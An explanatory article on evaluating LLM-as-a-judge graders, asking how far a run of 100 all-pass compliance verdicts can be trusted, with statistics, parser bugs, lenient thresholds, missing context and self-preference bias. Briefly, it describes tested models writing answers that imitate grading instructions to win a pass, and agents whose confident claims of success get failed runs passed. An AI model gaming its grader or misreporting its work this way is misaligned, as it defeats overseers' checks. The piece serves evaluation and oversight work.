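# How far to trust a single unvalidated LLM judge that scores rule compliance

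## How a language model scores rule compliance

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a text obeys a rule. The text is usually another language model's response to a user. A company might use a judge to check whether its customer-service chatbot ever promises refunds the company does not owe. A researcher might use one to measure how often a model breaks its developer's published rules of conduct. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and software manuals often call the judge a grader. For each response and rule, the judge gives a verdict of pass or fail.

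LLM judges took over much of this work from human raters because people are slow and much more expensive. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored models against their developers' published rules, reported spending $24.76 in total on judge calls and paying human raters an average of $14.33 an hour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, that study measured which of two answers people preferred, not whether an answer broke a rule. Later projects, several of which *FairJudge* (2026) lists, trained models specifically for judging or gave them explicit scoring criteria.

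### From the rule to the score

Suppose the rule is "The response must not give medical advice that the user did not ask for." A user asks a chatbot for a packing list for a three-day hike. The chatbot lists boots, a rain jacket and two litres of water, then adds, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen each morning so your knees don't swell." The user did not ask for medical advice, so the correct verdict is fail. A scoring program derives a verdict from the rule, request and response in several steps.

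Scoring starts with a rule written in ordinary language. Databricks' *Create a guidelines LLM judge*, a manual page for a commercial judge, recommends wording as specific as "The response must not include specific pricing amounts or percentages" over "Don't talk about money". The invented rule above is only moderately specific. It doesn't establish whether "bring sunscreen" counts as medical advice, and the judge will resolve such gaps somehow, possibly in different ways for different responses.

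The judge's prompt can contain a fixed rule, or the program can insert a separate rule for each item from the dataset. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), allows both. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that the prompt's field for the rule takes its text from a dataset column called "target". If that column is empty, the judge receives a prompt with a blank where the rule should be.

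The judge also receives the response and any context supplied with it. By default, Inspect supplies the original prompt and the final answer but leaves out the conversation between them. This could change the verdict on the medical-advice rule. If the hiker had sent a second message asking what to take for sore knees, the ibuprofen sentence would answer that question, but the judge would not see the question. Databricks' judge accepts additional context, such as retrieved documents or a user's stated preferences, and a rule can refer to these by name. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), which scores models against regulations and company policies, cuts every response to a fixed number of characters before the judge sees it, so a violation beyond the cut cannot affect the verdict.

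The program then inserts all of this into a template, the judge prompt. Inspect's standard template has slots for the question, the answer, the rule and the grading instructions. The model under test wrote the answer, which may contain text that looks like part of the template or like an instruction to award a good grade. Inspect therefore puts markers around each slot, containing a random code that is new for every request. The model under test cannot forge these markers because it wrote its answer before the code existed. A developer can also write a template for a particular rule. UK AISI gives one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with instructions to grade a response as correct if it pushes back on misinformation and as incorrect if it reinforces the user's false premise.

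Then the program sends the prompt to a model. Developers normally choose the model, but if they don't name a grader in Inspect, the model under evaluation grades its own answers. The judge also runs at the provider's default settings unless developers change them. These defaults often include a non-zero temperature, which makes the choice of each word partly random. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can then change from one run to the next.

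The judge returns text in a format set by the prompt. Inspect's default instructions call for some reasoning, then a last line reading "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Databricks returns "yes" or "no", a written rationale for the verdict, and an error field in case the evaluation failed. In Promptfoo, a testing tool for language-model applications, the judge writes a structured record with a reason, a score between 0 and 1, and a true-or-false field called "pass".

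A parser turns this text into the verdict that the evaluation records. Inspect's parser uses a search pattern that takes the last grade in the output, so an earlier "GRADE: C" that the judge merely quoted from the response does not count. Some parsers' rules produce passes. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, if the judge omits the "pass" field, any score above zero becomes a pass unless the developer has set a threshold. Without a threshold, a response passes even if the judge gives it 0.1 out of 1, evidently meaning that it is poor. A response also passes if "pass" is true and the score is zero, but fails if both fields are missing. A scorer from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, returns full marks when it finds no scoring criteria, even though no language model has judged anything.

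Last, the program combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of responses that passed. When Inspect's parser cannot find a grade in the judge's output, it records the response as unscored and leaves it out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable grade. The reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two count. By the same arithmetic, a compliance score of 100% could mean 100 passes among 100 responses, or 60 passes and 40 responses on which the judge produced nothing usable. The percentage alone does not distinguish these cases, but a reader with the logs can, because Inspect stores the counts of scored and unscored samples.

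### Rules that code can check and rules that need reading

Code can check some rules without a language model. One of Databricks' sample requirements is that a response should "Not exceed 150 words", and a few lines of code can count the words with the same result every time, at practically no cost. Code can also confirm that a response is valid JSON (a standard data format) or contains a required disclaimer word for word.

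Other rules depend on what the response means. A search for drug names would flag the hiking answer, but it would miss "take something for the swelling" and wrongly flag a packing list for a user who had asked which painkillers to bring. Applying the rule requires working out whether a sentence amounts to advice and whether the user requested it. Microsoft's *Grader*, the manual page for another judge, argues for using judges for this reason and gives the clarity of an explanation as an example of what no static check can assess.

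Many real rules can be only partly checked by code. Databricks has a sample rule against phrases that minimise a customer's concerns, "like 'simply', 'just', or 'obviously'". Code will find every "just", including the harmless one in "your refund has just arrived". Another sample rule combines four requirements: a greeting, an answer to the user's question, an offer of further help, and the 150-word limit. A fail does not show which requirement the response missed, and a pass depends on the judge having counted the words correctly. It is better to split such a rule, using code for the countable part and the judge for the rest. Rhodes and Singer propose the same division for one of their measures, with a fixed program for rules that a required phrase can satisfy and a separate score for those that need interpretation.

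### Comparing verdicts with the right answers

Anyone can check a word count by recounting, but checking a judge's verdict on a rule that requires reading the response takes a second opinion. The opinion treated as correct is usually called the reference label. Human annotators can supply it, or it can follow from how someone built the item. For example, if a researcher inserts a drug dose into a harmless packing list, the label is "violation". Once every response has both a verdict and a reference label, each falls into one of four cells, one for each combination of the two.

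| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdict: fail** | caught violation ($A$) | false fail ($B$) |
| **Judge's verdict: pass** | missed violation ($C$) | correct pass ($D$) |

Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- The catch rate is the share of real violations that the judge fails, $A/(A+C)$.
- The false-fail rate is the share of compliant responses that the judge wrongly fails, $B/(B+D)$.
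- The violation rate is the share of all responses that really break the rule, $(A+C)/(A+B+C+D)$.

The catch rate and the false-fail rate describe the judge, at least on this kind of material. The evaluation is meant to measure the violation rate of the model under test.

Suppose 10 responses in 100 are violations. The judge fails 6 of them and passes 4, and it also fails 9 of the 90 compliant responses. Its catch rate is 60%, its false-fail rate is 10%, and the violation rate is 10%. The evaluation will report 85 passes (the 4 missed violations plus the 81 correct passes), although 90 responses were compliant. The two kinds of error partly offset each other, so the reported pass rate is close to the true compliance rate even though the judge misses 40% of violations.

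Papers differ in which class they treat as "positive", the class that a test is supposed to find, so the same statistic can measure different things in different papers. Ahmed and colleagues code adherence to a rule as 1, whereas Rhodes and Singer code a violation as 1. Recall is the share of the positive class that a judge labels correctly. If violations are positive, recall is the catch rate, which is 60% in the example. If compliance is positive, recall is the share of compliant responses that the judge passes, which is 90% for the same verdicts, and the catch rate is called specificity. A judge that passed every response would have a recall of 0% if violations are positive and 100% if compliance is. The three rates above treat violations as positive, so readers need to convert figures from papers with the opposite convention before comparing them.

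### One hundred passes

Suppose a team tests its chatbot against the medical-advice rule. It collects 100 responses, calls a single judge once per response, and keeps only the word "pass" or "fail". The parser reads all 100 outputs without trouble, and every one is a pass, so the team reports 100% compliance. This is an all-pass result, meaning a set of verdicts with no fails.

The team has no rationales, which are the judge's written reasons, such as a note that a response mentions no drug, symptom or treatment. (Inspect, Databricks and Promptfoo all call for reasons by default, so a team that used one of them has probably changed the instructions or discarded the reasons.) The team also has no negative control, which is a response certain to break the rule, such as the packing list with the ibuprofen dose, placed among the others to see whether the judge fails it. It has no human labels,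 which are verdicts from people who read the same responses and used the same rule. With human labels, the team could also have calculated an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance.

The team used one judge and one call, so it did not check the scores by sending the same responses to that judge again or by having a different model score them. It also did not calibrate the judge on labelled examples of passes and fails, which Promptfoo advises developers to do before they rely on a judge in automated testing.

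In the two-by-two table, $A$ and $B$ are therefore both zero, and $C + D = 100$. The team does not know how many of the 100 responses are missed violations ($C$) and how many are correct passes ($D$).

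## What 100 passes out of 100 can show

Two unknown quantities lie behind the team's 100 passes: how often the chatbot breaks the medical-advice rule, and how often the judge notices. Call the violation rate $v$, the judge's catch rate $s$ and its false-fail rate $f$. A response can receive a fail because it is a violation and the judge catches it, which has probability $vs$, or because it is compliant and the judge wrongly fails it, which has probability $(1-v)f$. The chance $q$ that the judge fails a given response is therefore

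$$q = vs + (1-v)f$$

In the earlier example, 10% of the responses were violations, and the judge had a catch rate of 60% and a false-fail rate of 10%. That gives $q = 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15$, which matches the judge's 15 fails in 100. Epidemiologists use the same sum of true and false positives. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses it to calculate how many positive results to expect from an imperfect test for a disease. A parser that turns fails into passes has the same effect as a judge that never fails anything, so $s$ and $f$ here describe the whole process from prompt to recorded verdict.

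### How many violations 100 passes can hide

If each response independently has the same chance $q$ of failing, the chance of 100 passes in a row is $(1-q)^{100}$. This is below 0.05 when $q$ is above 0.0295, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the judge fails fewer than about 3% of responses of this kind. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. It puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without the event.

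The error bar that most evaluation software prints is useless in this case. It comes from the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and this is zero when $p = 1$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 100 passes in 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the fail rate runs from 0 to 3.7%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the figure above because the interval is two-sided.

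These bounds apply to $q$, the rate at which the judge fails responses. To bound the violation rate $v$, the team also needs the catch rate $s$. If the judge never fails a compliant response ($f = 0$), then $q = vs$ and the bound on $v$ is $0.0295/s$.

| Catch rate $s$ | 95% upper bound on the violation rate $v$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% |
| 0 | no bound |

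Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured catch rates typically below 0.25 for 14 judges on one task, so a rate of 0.25 is plausible. Assuming $f = 0$ is the cautious choice for a judge with any real ability to catch violations, because any false fails would account for part of the 3% and leave less for violations. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, the bound on $v$ drops to 1.1%, but the team can't claim this lower bound because it hasn't measured $f$.

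The last row of the table matters most for the team because it has no evidence that its judge's catch rate is above zero. The 100 passes could come from an excellent judge scoring a chatbot that never breaks the rule, or from a judge that never fails anything scoring a chatbot that adds unrequested medical advice to every response. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct, which produces a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish them. With 100,000 passes the bound on $q$ would shrink to 0.003%, but the last row would still read "no bound". The standard correction for judge error doesn't help either, because it divides by $s - f$,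 which is zero for a judge that passes everything.

Veterinary epidemiologists face the same difficulty when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection and every test has come back negative. They usually choose a "design prevalence", a low infection rate that they would want to detect, and calculate how likely the survey was to miss an infection at that level (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). The calculation needs the test's sensitivity (its catch rate).

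The team could do the same with a violation rate of 5%. If the judge's catch rate is 0.9, a chatbot with that violation rate would get 100 passes only 1% of the time, so 100 passes would be good evidence that the chatbot's violation rate isn't 5%. If the catch rate is 0.25, the chatbot would get 100 passes 28% of the time. The team would need 239 responses to bring that chance down to 5%, compared with 66 for the better judge. Meletis and colleagues also observe that researchers can't learn anything about an infection by testing a population without it, except perhaps how often the test gives false positives. Likewise, if the chatbot is compliant, the team can use its 100 passes to learn about the judge's false-fail rate but not its catch rate.

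### An unbroken run as evidence about the judge

The 100 passes cannot reveal the catch rate, but they are some evidence that the judge is stuck, meaning that it passes everything regardless of content. A working judge makes some mistakes, both passing violations and failing compliant responses. Suppose it wrongly fails 2% of compliant responses and the chatbot is perfectly compliant. The judge will then pass all 100 responses with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. A stuck judge will pass all 100 every time, so this result is about 7.5 times as likely with a stuck judge as with a working one.

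To get the odds that the judge is stuck, the team has to multiply this likelihood ratio by the odds it would have given before seeing the verdicts. If it thought that 1 judge set-up in 20 is stuck, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the new odds are about 0.4 to 1. The probability rises from 5% to 28%, so the judge is still probably not stuck. A team that started at 1% would end at 7%, and one that started at 50% because it had just rewritten its parser would end at 88%.

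The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed false-fail rate. It is 1.1 at a rate of 0.1%, 2.7 at 1%, and 169 at 5%. If a rule is so clear that a competent judge almost never fails a compliant response, 100 passes are expected and provide very little evidence about whether the judge is stuck.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster. A judge may apply the medical-advice rule correctly to nearly everything but wrongly fail any packing list that mentions sunscreen. If no list in this batch mentions sunscreen, a working judge can easily pass all 100 responses. If the 100 responses carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the working judge's chance of passing them all rises to 67% and the ratio falls to 1.5. Violations among the responses would instead raise the ratio. If the chatbot breaks the rule in 2% of responses and the working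 judge catches 90% of violations, that judge passes all 100 only about 2% of the time, and the ratio rises to 46.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how repeated agreement affects confidence when there is a small risk of hidden failure. In one example, a Roman pot could come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, and 1 pot in 100 is contaminated with additives that make the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive tests. Further positives reduce it towards 50%, because a long run of positives is more likely to come from a contaminated pot than from an uncontaminated one.

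The same calculation for the team needs some invented starting beliefs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge is stuck, and the chatbot is equally likely to be fully compliant or to break the rule in 10% of responses. Suppose a working judge has a catch rate of 90% and a false-fail rate of 2%. If errors are independent, the probabilities change as follows.

| Passes so far, with no fails | Judge is stuck | Chatbot is compliant |
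|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 70% |
| 40 | 19% | 89% |
| 100 | 44% | 78% |
| 200 | 86% | 57% |

The first 40 passes raise confidence in the chatbot because one with a 10% violation rate would probably have produced a fail by then. After that, the lack of false fails increasingly suggests that the judge is stuck on "pass", and confidence in the chatbot falls back towards its starting point. If the team could rule out the 5% chance of a stuck judge, 100 passes would instead raise the probability of compliance above 99.9%. These figures depend on the invented inputs, and the later decline would be much slower with a false-fail rate of 0.1%.

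Sometimes outside knowledge immediately shows that a judge's recorded results are wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used a judge to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions after a simulated user had challenged them. The first run recorded 190 answers as correct, none as incorrect and 10 as retracted. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. Their parser searched the judge's output for "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT", so it had recorded every incorrect verdict as a correct one. They advise checking whether any outcome known to occur has a count of zero before trusting any label. The medical-advice team could apply this check only if someone had already seen the chatbot break the rule.

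### Ten rules on 100 responses

A team might try to strengthen its result by having the judge check the same 100 responses against ten rules, but the resulting 1,000 verdicts aren't independent. A cautious two-line answer will probably obey all ten rules, while a long and chatty one may break several. So even if all 1,000 verdicts are passes, the team can't use the rule of three to put the fail rate below 0.3%, as it could with 1,000 independent observations.

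Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment for grouped observations, such as those made on cows from the same herd. The design effect is

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by $D$ gives the effective sample size. Here $b = 10$. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 1,000 verdicts are worth about 357 independent ones, and the bound on the fail rate is 0.8%. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 182, and the bound is 1.6%. With $\rho = 1$, each response counts once and the bound returns to 3%.

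The team cannot estimate $\rho$ from its own verdicts because they do not vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, and on one reading-comprehension test they were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. But both kinds of standard error are computed from each score's deviation from the average. When every score is a pass, every deviation is zero, so both standard errors are zero too.

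Pooling the rules also means that a bound of 0.3% would apply to the average over ten rules, so one rule could have a fail rate near 3% if the other nine had none. For the medical-advice rule alone, the team still has only 100 observations. The design effect also assumes that different responses are independent, which is false for a judge that is stuck on pass. Its 1,000 passes all have the same cause, so they add very little to the first 100 as evidence of whether the judge can give a fail at all.

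### Two systems with perfect scores

Suppose the team scores a second chatbot and it also gets 100 passes. If the judge has the same catch rate and false-fail rate for both chatbots, their expected fail rates differ by

$$q_1 - q_2 = (v_1 - v_2)(s - f)$$

The observed difference is zero. That could be because the chatbots are equally compliant, or because $s - f$ is zero and the judge would give them the same score regardless of compliance. Chance could also hide a real difference. With a catch rate of 0.25 and no false fails, a chatbot that breaks the rule in 10% of responses gets a perfect score 8% of the time. Miller recommends comparing chatbots request by request because this usually gives more precise results, but here every difference is zero. The team can report a tie in the scores but cannot conclude that the chatbots are equally compliant.

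Scores that do differ can also mislead, because a judge may assess one system more accurately than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to grade two smaller models' answers to mathematics questions. The models' true accuracies were 0.3 percentage points apart, but the better model scored 4.6 points lower in the raw verdicts.

### When an all-pass result is credible

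A perfect score may mean that the chatbot obeys the rule. Many rules are easy for a capable model, and a chatbot that writes packing lists has little reason to recommend painkillers. A perfect score is also the best result a compliant system can get, so a team that treated every such score as a malfunction could never recognise success. The score is believable if there is evidence that the same set-up would have produced fails had there been violations.

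Another system's responses to the same 100 requests are a good source of such evidence. The team keeps the judge, prompt and parser unchanged and scores an older chatbot. Suppose the judge fails 12 of the older chatbot's responses, and someone reads those 12 and finds that 9 do contain unrequested medical advice. This rules out the stuck-judge explanation, in which the judge never fails anything, so the "no bound" row of the table no longer applies. The team can also reasonably infer that the new chatbot is more compliant than the old one, provided the judge's error rates are similar for both.

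The nine confirmed violations do not give a catch rate, because nobody has checked the older chatbot's 88 passes for violations that the judge missed. The judge may also work better on one chatbot than the other. Fiedler measured this kind of difference with Youden's J, which here is the catch rate minus the false-fail rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.382 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 for those from Gemma 3 12B, and the 95% interval around the lower figure included zero. These were exam questions, so the gap may be smaller or larger for rule compliance. A gap could arise there if the older chatbot writes "take 400 mg of ibuprofen", which the judge catches, while the newer one writes "many hikers find an anti-inflammatory helpful", which it passes.

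What 100 passes can show also depends on the requests. If only 10 of them mention an ache or injury that might prompt the chatbot to give advice, the passes on the other 90 are nearly automatic. With 10 passes out of 10, the fail rate on requests that do mention one could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound), even if the judge missed no violations. Medical reviewers look for similar weaknesses when a drug trial reports no harmful effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial studied, and for how long.

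Other facts can raise or lower the prior odds. A filter that removes drug names before the user sees a response makes 100 passes more plausible, while many customer complaints about medical advice make them less plausible. A team with no second chatbot to compare can also write a few responses that break the rule and check that the judge fails them.

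## Why a judge may pass everything

Suppose the team adds the packing list with the ibuprofen dose to its 100 responses, and the judge passes that too. The judge model may be too lenient, the team may have left out text the model needed, or the parser may have recorded a fail as a pass. These faults need different fixes. If the judge fails the packing list, the other 100 responses may have passed only because the requests gave the chatbot no opportunity to break the rule.

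### Poor discrimination or a high threshold

A judge may be lenient because it can't tell violations from compliant responses, or because it separates them fairly well but returns a fail only when the evidence is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, measures these two causes separately. It assumes that each response supplies a varying amount of evidence of a violation, with real violations supplying more on average. It also assumes that the judge returns a fail whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

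Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for violations and the average for compliant responses, in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which assume that both kinds of response have the same spread. In terms of the catch rate $s$ and the false-fail rate $f$, they are

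$$d' = z(s) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(s) + z(f)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. A $d'$ of zero means that the judge fails violations no more often than it fails compliant responses. A positive $c$ means that it leans towards passing, and a negative $c$ that it leans towards failing.

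*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop to carry out a task. Each judge read the record of an agent's run and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The table applies the formulas to the error rates of two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with failed runs counted as violations.

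| Judge and material | Catch rate $s$ | False-fail rate $f$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all runs | 69.0% | 3.2% | 2.35 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all runs | 87.2% | 19.1% | 2.01 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o, hard runs | 17.2% | 9.3% | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard runs | 64.6% | 52.3% | 0.32 | −0.22 |

Over all runs, GPT-4o missed 31% of the failures and Claude Haiku missed 13%, even though GPT-4o was slightly better at telling failures from successes. The formulas predict that GPT-4o with Claude Haiku's threshold would have caught about 90% of the failures and wrongly failed about 15% of the successes. GPT-4o therefore missed so many failures mainly because its threshold for reporting one was high.

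The 284 hard runs come mostly from cases on which the human annotators had disagreed. On these runs, both judges barely distinguished successes from failures. Claude Haiku caught 65% of the failures but also marked 52% of the successes as failures, so its higher catch rate comes from failing more runs of both kinds.

The distinction matters when fixing a judge because a stricter prompt may lower its threshold but can't supply knowledge it lacks. Dong and colleagues studied how 44 open models decide whether an action is warranted, a different task from judging. They altered the internal activations of four models, then retrained the original models to imitate the altered versions. This moved the threshold without significantly changing how well the models told warranted actions from unwarranted ones.

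Dong and colleagues also reversed the wording of their questions, so that "no" meant "act". In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward answering "no". A judge biased toward "yes" would look lenient if asked whether a response obeys the rule, and strict if asked whether it breaks the rule.

Changing the temperature can change more than the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found that temperature changed both discrimination and the threshold. The spread of the evidence also differed between correct and incorrect answers in every condition. If the spreads are also unequal for judges, the values in the table are approximations.

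The medical-advice team cannot calculate either number for its judge because the team has not measured $s$. The formulas also give no usable answer for a judge that passes everything, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity.

### How much lenient judges miss

Jain and colleagues measured these low catch rates in a study of programming feedback. They had 14 language models write feedback on each of 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the researchers used those labels to calculate error rates.

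Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 90.7% of the time, while a program that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

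Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but it also wrongly failed 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its $d'$ is 1.07, almost the same as the 1.08 for a judge exactly at the limits above, but its $c$ is 0.45 rather than 1.21. It seems to have caught more wrong feedback because it failed feedback more readily, not because it was better at telling wrong feedback from valid feedback.

Sun and colleagues found a large cluster of lenient judges and a smaller strict one that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. Failures made up 57% of the runs, which gave the judges somewhat more chances to be too lenient, but this explains only a small part of the gap. One judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, passed almost every hard run, including 98.8% of the successes and 98.5% of the failures.

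In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the prompt changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5–7%. If the verdict depends mainly on the agent's text, a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is likely to pass. A chatbot that writes "this isn't medical advice, but 400 mg of ibuprofen usually helps" might likewise pass because of its disclaimer, although Sun and colleagues did not test this.

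Leniency can also depend on how good the responses are. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy on postponed exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness, from 0 to 2. The human average was 1.240 and the judge's was 1.442. With a less compressed version of the same small model, the human average rose to 1.434, and the judge matched the human consensus on 30 answers, up from 18. So the judge disagreed with people more often about the weaker system, and on average in its favour, though with 43 questions this is suggestive at best.

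The closest published case to an all-pass result is *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), which compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. They scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers, from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. One criterion was how well the answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. Nearly all the AI ratings on this criterion were perfect, but the clinicians found bias in some of the same answers.

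GPT-5 was among those judges, even though it scored more harshly than the clinicians on 8 of the 11 criteria. A judge's general strictness is therefore weak evidence that it can catch violations of a particular rule. The AI judges had the full scoring guide and four examples of human scores, so a lack of instructions is not an obvious explanation. They may have been unable to recognise bias in a Rwandan setting, or recognised it but set too high a threshold for lowering the score. We can't tell which from ratings that hardly vary. The clinicians' scores are also a consensus reached through discussion, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with clinicians is an imperfect measure of correctness.

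### Evidence that never reaches the judge

A judge can apply the rule correctly to everything in its prompt and still return the wrong verdict if the prompt omits relevant context. Williams and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a user asked for nearby bridges over 30 feet and a chatbot suggested the Brooklyn Bridge. The answer looks ordinary unless the reader knows that the user had earlier mentioned losing their job, which makes the request a possible sign of suicidal intent. A judge that receives only the last question and answer has little reason to fail the response.

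Records of an agent's actions matter for similar reasons. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or checked its answer in the environment, even if the answer was right. A guessed answer can be identical to a researched one, so nobody can apply this rule from the final answer alone. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the judges' prompts, average accuracy fell by 7.2 points. The drop was several times as large on web tasks, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed.

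The judge may also lack the policy itself. Farinas and colleagues' assistant searched a small collection of policy documents and wrote its answer from the passages it found, and the judge received the same passages. On two questions, the search missed the passage of the privacy policy that governed the request, so an answer could agree with every passage in the judge's prompt and still contradict the university's policy. Giving the judge the same evidence as the system under test makes it easy to check whether the system used that evidence properly, but hides any error that began with the search.

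If the software cuts off the end of a response, it may hide a prohibited drug dose, and the judge will wrongly pass the response. But if the rule requires a closing disclaimer, the same cut will make the judge wrongly fail a compliant response. Because missing text tends to produce passes on prohibitions and fails on requirements, it is a better explanation for 100 passes on the medical-advice rule than for 100 passes on a rule that requires a disclaimer.

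A judge may also wrongly pass a response when its prompt omits the message that triggers a conditional rule. For example, under the rule "If the user mentions chest pain, the response must tell them to call emergency services," any response complies if the user has not mentioned chest pain. If the user mentioned it three messages ago and the judge's prompt omits that message, even a judge with excellent discrimination will always treat the condition as false and pass a response that doesn't mention emergency services.

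The medical-advice rule is conditional too, and a judge that does not receive the user's messages has to guess whether the user asked for the advice. A team can reduce the guessing by supplying the whole conversation and allowing a third verdict, such as "cannot tell". The software then has to handle that verdict correctly, and this often goes wrong.

### A judge that favours its own family

A judge may give undeserved passes because of self-preference, the tendency to treat its own output, or output from related models, more favourably than it deserves. This can happen when a team uses the same company's models for the chatbot and the judge, or when an evaluation tool has the chatbot grade itself by default. Most research on self-preference asks judges to choose between two answers, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026)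 studied pass-or-fail verdicts on individual requirements. The researchers used requirements that code can check, such as "no commas" or a test that a program must pass, so they knew which verdicts were wrong.

Their measure compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. In terms of catch rates it is

$$R = \frac{1 - s_{\text{own}}}{1 - s_{\text{other}}}$$

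where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the judge's catch rate on its own output and $s_{\text{other}}$ is its average catch rate on output from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone also has a ratio of 1, so the measure separates self-preference from general leniency.

On a set of programming tests, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, about 20. Although 97% of its verdicts were correct, its mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own programs. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which includes 1, the value for no self-preference.

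Pombal and colleagues also looked at medical conversations, where they had no known correct answers and used a majority vote of five judges instead. Self-preference was stronger for requirements not to do something, which is discouraging for prohibitions like the medical-advice rule. But several judges scored their own responses more harshly than those of other models, including Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71.

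Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response does little to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the difference. The judges probably respond to something in the text, such as a familiar style or a shared misconception.

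Other results are mixed. In the Rwandan study, the odds of Gemini 2.5 Pro giving a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own model family, while MedGemma tended to give its own family's answers lower ratings. The clinicians favoured answers written by people more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own family. Farinas and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models, but two outside judges also ranked it first, and its lead was too small to confirm or rule out self-preference.

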